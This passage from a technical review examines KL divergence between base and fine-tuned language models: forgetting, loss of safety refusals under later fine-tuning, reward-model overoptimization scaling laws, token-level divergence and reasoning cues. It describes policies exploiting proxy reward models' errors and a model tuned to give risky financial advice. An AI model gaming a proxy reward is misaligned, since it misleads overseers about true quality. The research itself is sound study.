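This result is consistent with a link between KL and forgetting, because the Self-SFT models also ended up with larger KLs. It shows that training on data from the nearest successful distribution doesn't guarantee a tuned model close to the base. Chen and colleagues drew five responses to each prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs. One plausible explanation for the larger KLs is that the models fitted those particular responses too closely. ParityMNIST has only ten possible answers, so this problem is much smaller there.

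When the model generated new responses at the start of every epoch and trained on the correct ones, SFT matched or beat the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty wasn't the main reason for GRPO's low forgetting.

### Safety and helpfulness during later fine-tuning

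Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else has already trained to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals can weaken even if the new data is harmless. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this weakening against KL. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 3B to 32B parameters and a Mistral model for safety, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether training updated all the weights. The reference model was the safety-trained model just before the mathematics training.

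Safety and helpfulness both fell as per-token KL from the reference model rose, and larger models kept more of each. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in all the models. Further tests with Mistral across 48 fine-tuning settings and two datasets gave a similar threshold. Most settings stayed between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

Safety had no such common curve, because it also depended on how the reference model had been trained. Sabbaghi and colleagues designed a method, FRPO, that prepares a model for later fine-tuning. Where ordinary training maximises the average reward of the current model, FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a given KL of it could have. For a fixed setting λ, this leads to maximising

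$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

together with the usual KL penalty. The exponential gives the most weight to responses with low rewards. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Their averages are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the formula gives 0.9 for the consistent model and 0.45 for the other.

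The consistent model is preferable because making it behave badly would require a larger KL divergence. Raising the second model's share of bad responses from 10% to 50% can take as little as 0.51 nats, so later fine-tuning of that size could reduce its average reward to 0.5. The consistent model gives bad responses with probability zero, so no fine-tuning with a finite KL divergence from it can lower its reward.

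GRPO models had the highest safety reward when later fine-tuning moved them only slightly. As KL grew, their safety fell below that of FRPO models with λ = 0.2. Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, which suggests the FRPO models didn't stay safer by learning less from the new data. Fine-tuning with the same KL can therefore reduce safety by very different amounts in two models.

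The theory is less precise about how to choose λ. It limits the KL over whole responses, but the team used the per-token range of 0.02 to 0.3 to predict that the best λ would lie between 0.09 and 0.35. The best value they tested, 0.2, is in that range. For responses of 100 tokens, the whole-response KL would be 100 times as large, and the predicted λ a tenth as large. The match therefore doesn't confirm the theory, though it is a useful rule of thumb for these runs.

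### Optimising against a stand-in for human judgement

In RLHF, KL also serves as a measure of how strongly training has optimized for a reward model's score. The reward model scores some bad responses highly, and the more strongly a method selects for the score, the more it also selects for these mistakes.

To study this, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human judgements would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with another reward model. Their design has four steps:

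1. A 6B "gold" reward model, trained on human comparisons, defines the true reward.
2. The gold model compares pairs of responses, producing 100,000 comparisons.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from those comparisons.
4. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning selects for the proxy's score, and the gold model then scores the results.

The reference model was a GPT-3 model after supervised fine-tuning, usually with 1.2B parameters. The gold reward at first rose with KL(tuned || reference), then levelled off and in many runs fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

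Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold reward under each method. They set the reward of the reference model to zero and wrote *d* for the square root of the KL. For best-of-n sampling,

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves, differ between the two methods, and are unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors dominate. The square root of KL is a natural scale because KL grows with the square of a small change in the probabilities, so doubling the change multiplies KL by about four.

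Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. With suitable coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve is therefore flatter around its maximum.

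The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), successfully predicted the gold reward up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selecting for their scores did less damage. The size of the language model mattered less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for models of 1.2B and 6B parameters, although the team tested only those two sizes.

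Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls mainly because training produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. For example, a proxy that gives longer answers higher scores may continue to do so after extra length stops improving the answers. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward still rises by half a point on average for each one-point rise in the proxy score.

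### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same KL

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling gave different gold rewards at equal KL. Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n sampling did, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

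Best-of-n sampling raises reward with relatively little KL because it changes a response's probability only according to its rank on the proxy. Two responses with nearly the same rank keep nearly the same relative probabilities. Reinforcement learning has no such restriction, so updates that raise the proxy score can also change wording that barely affects it. Those changes add to KL without adding to either reward. Gao and colleagues note that, conversely, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

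Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not improve the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. For the gold reward, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. It still weakens the case for treating the penalty as a fix for a faulty reward, because in these runs the penalty controlled how far the model moved from the reference without making that movement more useful.

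They also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the formula predicts that the final gold reward will be β*d* log *k* higher than a single round would produce. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that square roots of KL add up across rounds. KL isn't a distance, so the second assumption needs separate testing, which they left to future work.

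### The same rise and fall without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether such methods over-optimise too. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the term that keeps a model near its reference. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

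Win rates rose with KL and then fell under all three methods. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. The decline came almost immediately in the 1B model. The 6.9B model showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, which is their best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well. The results therefore support modelling the rise and fall in win rate using the square root of KL rather than KL itself, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

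Rafailov and colleagues also approximated KL(reference || tuned). The reference had learned from the preferred responses, so they averaged the log-ratio over those responses and reversed its sign. Win rates again rose and then fell as this estimate increased, so they could improve while the tuned model lost some probability on preferred responses.

### How much preference data a KL budget needs

Every proxy is trained on a finite number of comparisons, and more comparisons should allow more optimisation before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but found no simple law for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one.

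Their mathematical model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and has no information about any others. The best of *m* independent draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, so the data limits the possible gain however well a reward model uses it. The KL budget *K* imposes its own limit of σ√(2*K*), which is the same bound that Mroueh derived for a given KL. Together these give

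$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases in which the gain comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The formula suggests that a useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats. If *p* is 1, the two limits are equal at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. If *p* is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support only 6.4 nats. Because *p* is a simplification that nobody can measure in a real model, the formula doesn't give a budget in nats for an actual training run.

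The result also describes a ceiling on true reward rather than a decline. The proof assumes that the proxy gives each response the average true reward implied by the comparisons. Selecting for such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average, however large the KL. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that don't meet this assumption.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters as proxies. They varied the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward achievable with each proxy. They selected responses with best-of-n sampling or reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy score, rather than training a language model against the proxy.

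The peak reward followed the square root of log *M* closely, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The square root of log *M* fitted clearly better than *M* or the square root of *M*. It had only a small advantage over log *M*, which fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the 0.6B proxy. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because log *M* only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6.

The team increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit may therefore come from more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. The experiments are good evidence that returns from preference data diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence for the proposed KL budget, because best-of-n sampling never exceeded about 8 nats and the main fits tested only the data term.

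### Why one curve doesn't make a common scale

| Study | What KL predicted | Where equal or similar KL was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Forgetting, on one curve for SFT and reinforcement learning in the toy task | The language models fitted the curve less closely |
| Chen and colleagues | Less forgetting with GRPO than with either kind of SFT | SFT against Self-SFT, and one target task against another |
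| Sabbaghi and colleagues | A collapse in helpfulness at about 0.3 nats per token | Safety after GRPO against safety after FRPO |
| Gao and colleagues | The rise and fall of the gold reward within each method | Best-of-n sampling against reinforcement learning |
| Rafailov and colleagues | The rise and fall of win rates in most settings | The 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly declined |

When the starting model, task and method stay the same, longer training tends to move the model further in much the same direction. KL then predicts forgetting or over-optimisation because both also develop as training continues, so the number of training steps might predict them nearly as well.

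A harder test is whether runs that reach the same KL by different routes have the same outcome. They did in ParityMNIST, which makes the result notable despite the tiny network. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, runs with different KL penalties also had the same outcome at the same KL, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning differed from each other. The safety-trained models failed this test because fine-tuning of the same size damaged some starting models more than others.

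A KL threshold is specific to the set-up in which it was measured. Suppose a developer finds that answers from best-of-n sampling are best at 6 nats, then switches to reinforcement learning and stops training at 6 nats. That would probably be too early, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same improvement. The developer would have to measure quality at several KL values again after changing the method, the reward model or the task.

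## Token-by-token comparisons of base and tuned models

A total or average KL doesn't show where in a response two models differ. To find out, researchers sample a response from the tuned model, run both models over it and record the divergence between their next-token distributions at every position. Both models condition on the same preceding text, so a difference at one position can't come from different wording earlier in the response. They then examine how many values are close to zero, how large the largest are and where those occur.

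### How many positions change

For *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO. Each tuned model wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem. JS divergence from the base was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a model can stay close to its base at most positions without one.

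The team counts a JS divergence above 0.1 as high in most of its analyses. In the yes/no example, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a JS divergence of 0.10.

The percentages partly depend on truncation. The team sampled with top-p at 0.7 and compared the truncated distributions. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and training raises the probability of the leading one from 0.71 to 0.99. Both truncated distributions then contain only that token, so the JS divergence is zero, although KL(tuned || base) on the full distributions is 0.30 nats. A rise from 0.69 to 0.71, however, drops the second token from the truncated distribution and gives a JS divergence of 0.12. The team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and still found that most positions hardly changed, so truncation doesn't explain the sparsity.

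The team also found sparse changes in Mistral-Small-24B, in Qwen3-8B after a longer run, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two different limits on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The tighter limit changed fewer positions but led to higher peak divergences, so a model that changes at fewer positions doesn't necessarily have a smaller total divergence.

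SFT changed many more positions. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Divergence was higher throughout the responses, and the tuned model more often favored tokens that the base model had given low probability. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT as a method, because the training text also came from another model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiments, training only on a model's own correct responses kept it close to its starting point, so the source of the text may explain much of the difference.

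Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also compared the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The SFT figures below are for solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off.

| Measurement | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
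| KL on MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL on IFEval (following instructions) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average token rank shift | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The paper's main text doesn't state the direction of the KL, and values this small are presumably averages per token. The KL on IFEval was less than a quarter of the KL on mathematics after reinforcement learning, and about three quarters after SFT. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore changed the model much less on unrelated prompts than on mathematics. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0% on IFEval, close to the base model's 69.2%, while the SFT model's score fell to 41.4%.

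Huan and colleagues measured rank shift by generating text with the tuned model and comparing each token's rank under the tuned and base models. A token that moves from third place to first has shifted by two. In one example, a puzzle about weights, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after SFT. In another, a resignation email, 14 changed rank after reinforcement learning and 158 after SFT. These counts exaggerate the difference if the SFT model's answers were longer, which seems likely because its shifted tokens include many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

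### Where the changes occur

*Sparse but Critical* found that average divergence in both of its main reinforcement learning models was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end. The paper links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual responses were less regular, with large divergences scattered throughout.

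The models were already confident about the next token at most positions that hardly changed. Numerals, operators and other parts of mathematical expressions were common at these positions. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions.

Common function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations appeared often at high-divergence positions. But a list of such words doesn't predict where the models will disagree. "The" was one of the most frequent of these tokens, yet the divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences.

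*ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on text from a training corpus. The log-ratio between a model trained with reinforcement learning and a pretrained checkpoint was largest on tokens such as "Therefore", "So" and "boxed", which marks a final answer. The paper illustrates this with highlighted passages but doesn't give counts. Unlike the checkpoint, the reinforcement-learning model had also gone through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on high-quality text. The gap shrank substantially once the pretrained model had gone through it too, so the pattern can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

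The Qwen team also checked whether training had introduced tokens that the base model would hardly ever choose, looking only at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. At about 30% of these positions, the tuned model's first choice was also the base model's. The tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three at over 80% of the positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave it a probability below 1% at only about 5% of the positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

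### Swapping tokens between the models

A large divergence at a position doesn't show that the choice there affects the answer. To test this, the team generated responses with both models at once, in a procedure it calls cross-sampling:

1. One model, the primary model, writes the response.
2. Before each token, the software computes the JS divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.
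3. If the divergence is above a fixed threshold, the other model chooses that token.
4. After a set number of these interventions, the primary model finishes the response alone.

The table gives the average number of tokens changed per response, excluding cases where the second model chose the same token. It also gives the accuracy before and after the swaps.

| Test and training method | Tuned model's tokens in base responses | Accuracy | Base model's tokens in tuned responses | Accuracy |
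|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens with the SimpleRL model's choices was enough to raise the base model to the SimpleRL model's accuracy, and replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few made a measurable difference. The base model's substitutes mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they led to more wrong answers.

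On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base and SimpleRL models scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model alone. The team suggests that the mixture avoids some of the tuned model's mistakes. But with 32 responses to each of 30 problems, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that the high-divergence choices matter. They don't show that the base model could match the tuned one if given a 38-token hint, because the software ran the tuned model at every position to decide when to intervene and chose each new token based on all the text so far.

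With no limit on the number of swaps, a low enough threshold also makes the mixture almost the same as the tuned model. The paper proves a bound for the case where the rule uses KL instead of JS divergence. Suppose the tuned model chooses the token wherever the per-token KL(base || tuned) is above ε, and let *N* be the number of tokens the base model chooses in a response. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixture}\,\|\,\text{tuned})\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N]$$

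The proof uses the chain rule to write the KL divergence as a sum over token positions, with the expectation taken over text sampled from the mixture. A position adds nothing to the sum where the next token comes from the tuned model, because the mixture and the tuned model have the same next-token distribution there. Each position where the token comes from the base model adds at most ε.

The bound is too loose to explain why the accuracies match. The threshold for SimpleRL on AIME 2024 was 0.03, and responses had roughly 1,000 tokens. If 0.03 had been a KL threshold, the bound would have been about 28 nats, which allows very different behaviour. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points, the KL at the base model's positions would have to average about 0.00002 nats. The paper notes that the average at these positions is typically far below ε, but it doesn't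 show that the average is that small.

The experiments also used JS divergence, so the KL bound doesn't apply to them directly. The paper's bound for JS divergence uses a skewed form of the measure, weighted by how likely the mixture and the tuned model each are to produce the preceding text. This bound is also of little use for long responses, because at ε = 0.03 it exceeds the maximum JS divergence of 0.69 once the base model has chosen 24 tokens.

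If a few positions account for most of the gain, training might work better by concentrating on them. The team tested this with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving more weight to tokens whose distributions had changed most since the previous version of the model. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving more weight to the tokens that had changed least raised it to 44.9%. With three runs per setting, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is not evidence that high-divergence tokens in particular should get more weight in training.

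### How much depends on the opening

Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 300 steps of GRPO. They then compared each tuned model with its base model on the tuned model's own responses. KL in both directions peaked within the first two token positions and stayed small afterwards. This fits their finding that reinforcement learning made certain two-token openings, or cues, much more likely.

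A token-by-token comparison gives the base model the tuned model's opening and then measures how similarly the two continue. The divergences after the opening can therefore be small even when the two models would write different responses on their own. Suppose a base model answers with either a short guess or a long deliberation, and its first token determines which. If training makes the first token of a deliberation much more likely and changes nothing else, all the KL is at the first position, but the tuned model deliberates much more often.

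To test this directly, Wang and colleagues let the base Olmo model continue from an opening written by the tuned model, and the base model reached the tuned model's accuracy. Changing the base model's weights to make the cue more likely had a similar effect.

They also found cues without knowing the correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 responses from each on 30 training problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. On MATH-500, the opening chosen for Olmo scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of the 500 they tested.

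The chosen cue scored 77%, compared with 42% with no cue and between 27% and 47% for ten random openings, so disturbing the start of the response doesn't by itself explain the cue's success. Longer answers don't fully explain it either. The cue increased the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's and scored lower than no cue.

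The table compares the base model, the base model with the cue, and a model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained Olmo model is a released model, not the 300-step run. Each figure is the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Test | Olmo base | With cue | Trained Olmo | Qwen base | With cue | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
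| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |

For Qwen, the cue recovered nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on every test. For Olmo, it recovered the whole gain on MATH-500 but only about half on AIME 2024. The opening therefore doesn't account for the whole gain, at least for the released Olmo model on hard problems.

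This helps explain why the Qwen team needed dozens or hundreds of swaps, while Wang and colleagues fixed only two tokens. The Qwen team tested different models on AIME, where the cue explained only part of Olmo's gain. DAPO produced a much larger improvement than SimpleRL, and reproducing that improvement on AIME 2024 took about seven times as many swaps.

The effect of a cue also depends on its position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%. Inserting it at the start of any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

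Wang and colleagues traced the cue to Olmo's mid-training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that data and reran a shortened version of mid-training. Opening with "Chicken" then raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 37%, compared with 2% for the same opening after training on the original data. The model had therefore learned to associate an arbitrary word with a way of solving problems before any reinforcement learning.

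### What this implies about new learning

The simplest explanation of these results is that reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability between options that were already plausible under the base model. The ranks and swaps fit this explanation, and the cue experiments support it more directly. A fixed opening contains no information about the particular problem, so the ability to solve it after the cue was already in the base model. For Qwen on AIME 2024, the cue also raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 38% to 62%. Pass@*k* without a suitable opening can therefore underestimate what a base model can do.

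The rank results are weaker evidence because the researchers measured the base model's ranks after text that the tuned model had written. At the fiftieth step of a solution, the base model had 49 of the tuned model's steps in its context. It may rank a sensible next step highly even if it could not have reached that point on its own.

Plausible choices can also combine into a very unlikely response. If the base model gives each of 38 critical tokens a probability of one third, it will choose all 38 about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. It may still solve the problem more often than that, because many other responses may also be correct. Token ranks alone therefore can't be used to determine how often it would succeed.

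The 128-bit key from earlier shows that a sparse change that promotes only plausible tokens can encode entirely new information. Suppose the model writes the key as 128 zeros and ones, one token each. The base model has no information about the key, so it gives both digits a probability of 0.5 every time, and the correct digit is always among its top two choices. The tuned model always writes the correct digit, so the JS divergence at each of these positions is 0.22. If the key appears in a response of 3,500 tokens and nothing else has changed, fewer than 4% of positions differ.

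The rare tokens to which the base model gave a probability below 1% may also have a disproportionate effect. At a 5% share, a DAPO response with 200 high-divergence positions would have ten such tokens at those positions. The Qwen team acknowledges that these tokens may be important and notes that its stronger models promote them more often. Replacing only these tokens with the base model's choices would show how much of the gain depends on them.

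These comparisons all measure divergence on responses written by the tuned model, so, like KL(tuned || base), they can miss a method that the base model uses but the tuned model no longer does.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, many of them in the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tested. They expect cues to depend on what a model saw in training, and their data-editing experiments used models whose training data contained synthetic reasoning examples. They applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, and they warn that longer post-training pipelines may add abilities that a cue can't bring out.

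## When a large divergence reflects style, format or length

The idea that post-training mostly changes a model's style comes from a token-by-token comparison of chat models. If that idea is right, much of a large KL may come from greetings, headings and longer answers. In the earlier example, a mild change of style produced a larger KL than the 128-bit key did, so style can have this effect.

### Base ranks in chat models

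In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a base model already has the knowledge it needs and that tuning teaches it how to present that knowledge to users. They compared three pairs of 7B models: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Llama-2-Chat had gone through RLHF, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only had SFT.

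For each prompt, the tuned model writes an answer by always choosing its most likely next token. Each token's base rank is its rank among the base model's predictions, given the same prompt and the answer up to that token. The table gives the results for Llama-2-Chat over 1,000 prompts.

| Type of position | Base rank | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
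| Shifted | 4 or lower in the list | 7.8% |

The paper reports that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% that its Llama-2-Chat figures imply. So at least 93% of the tokens in Vicuna's and Mistral-Instruct's answers were among their base models' top three predictions.

"Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot" often appeared at shifted positions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Average per-token KL fell as the answers went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from the base model.

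Base rank is only a rough guide to KL, because the top token can stay the same after a large change in probabilities or be replaced after a tiny one, as in the earlier examples with two candidate tokens.

Still, a few shifted tokens can produce a large total KL. At a 7.8% share, a 200-token answer has about 16 shifted positions. Each shifted token is outside the base model's top three, so its base probability is at most 25%. If the tuned model always writes that answer, these 16 tokens alone add at least 22 nats to the sequence-level KL.

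The conclusion also depends on what counts as style. Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers as style. But if one model opens with "Sure" and another with "Sorry" when someone asks for help with a crime, the models differ in conduct, even though both words are common.

### What a prompted base model can do

If tuning mainly teaches style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example answers. The examples are friendly and well structured, and one responds to a question about torturing a friend by comforting the user and explaining the ethical problems.

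The test used 800 ordinary requests and 200 designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the others on safety. The table gives the average of all six scores, with the safety score in brackets.

| Base model | Base with a plain template | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
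|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |

These results are good evidence that a base model can act like an assistant without any change to its weights, but weaker evidence that tuning changed only style. The scores come from language models, which may rate an answer higher just because it is polished. Lin and colleagues didn't measure the KL between the prompted base models and the tuned ones, so models with similar scores could still give quite different answers. In one case, Mistral-Instruct incorrectly answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the prompted base model answered correctly. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

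### What later work found

*Nudging* (2024) applied the same measure to Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b, OLMo-7b and their tuned versions. It found that each base model differed from its tuned version mostly where the base model was uncertain. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 made up 11% of all positions but over 80% of shifted positions.

Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked at whole responses and found that tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content and produces longer responses that combine information the base model spreads over several answers. They also found that a prompted base model can imitate a tuned one surprisingly well. These results support the view that the base model already had much of the information, but they also show that a longer answer can be more informative.

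The hypothesis is more controversial for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial. But the two-token cues described earlier reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning in some models, so how superficial the change is seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the task.

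Base ranks alone can't show whether a divergence reflects style, because the share of shifted positions can be small after training for either style or reasoning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used base ranks to compare models trained for reasoning with their base model. After SFT meant to improve reasoning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, almost the same as in the chat models. After GRPO, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% were shifted, in line with the sparse changes that other studies found after RLVR.

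### Searching for the largest disagreements

A developer can look for the most important changes by reading the positions with the highest KL. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tried this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), comparing a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Neither is a base model, but the method would work the same way on a base model and its tuned version.

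One of the two models answered a set of real user prompts from a dataset called WildChat. The team ran both models over the answers and gave each position *i* a score:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{H_{1,i}+H_{2,i}}$$

The entropies *H*₁ and *H*₂ measure how uncertain each model is about the next token. The team approximated the KL from the 20 most likely tokens. At the highest-scoring positions, they generated 20 short continuations with each model and used another language model to describe how the two sets differed.

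The search found places where the models diverged, but most of the differences were in formatting or minor wording. In an algebra answer, the preview always opened an equation with two dollar signs, which puts it on a separate line, while the stable version always used one. In response to a request for an anniversary message, the preview wrote its headings with "##" and the stable version wrote them in bold. Kempf and colleagues report that the method didn't reveal more interesting differences in behaviour.

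The score itself favours formatting. Suppose one model chooses "##" with probability 0.99 and bold with probability 0.01, and the other does the reverse. The KL is 4.5 nats and the score is 40. If instead one model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the KL is 1.8 nats and the score is only 2.7. Dividing by entropy stops the search from returning positions where both models are unsure, but it also gives the highest scores to positions where the models are nearly certain of different tokens, which is often the case with formatting.

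The two revisions may also have differed mainly in format. Kempf and colleagues used two other methods to compare them, based on patterns in the text of the responses instead of in token probabilities. The differences found this way were mostly in formatting too. The share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

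On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, those text-based methods did identify the harmful advice. All the KL search examples come from the Gemini pair, so they don't show whether that search would also have found the harmful advice.

### How length adds up in reasoning models

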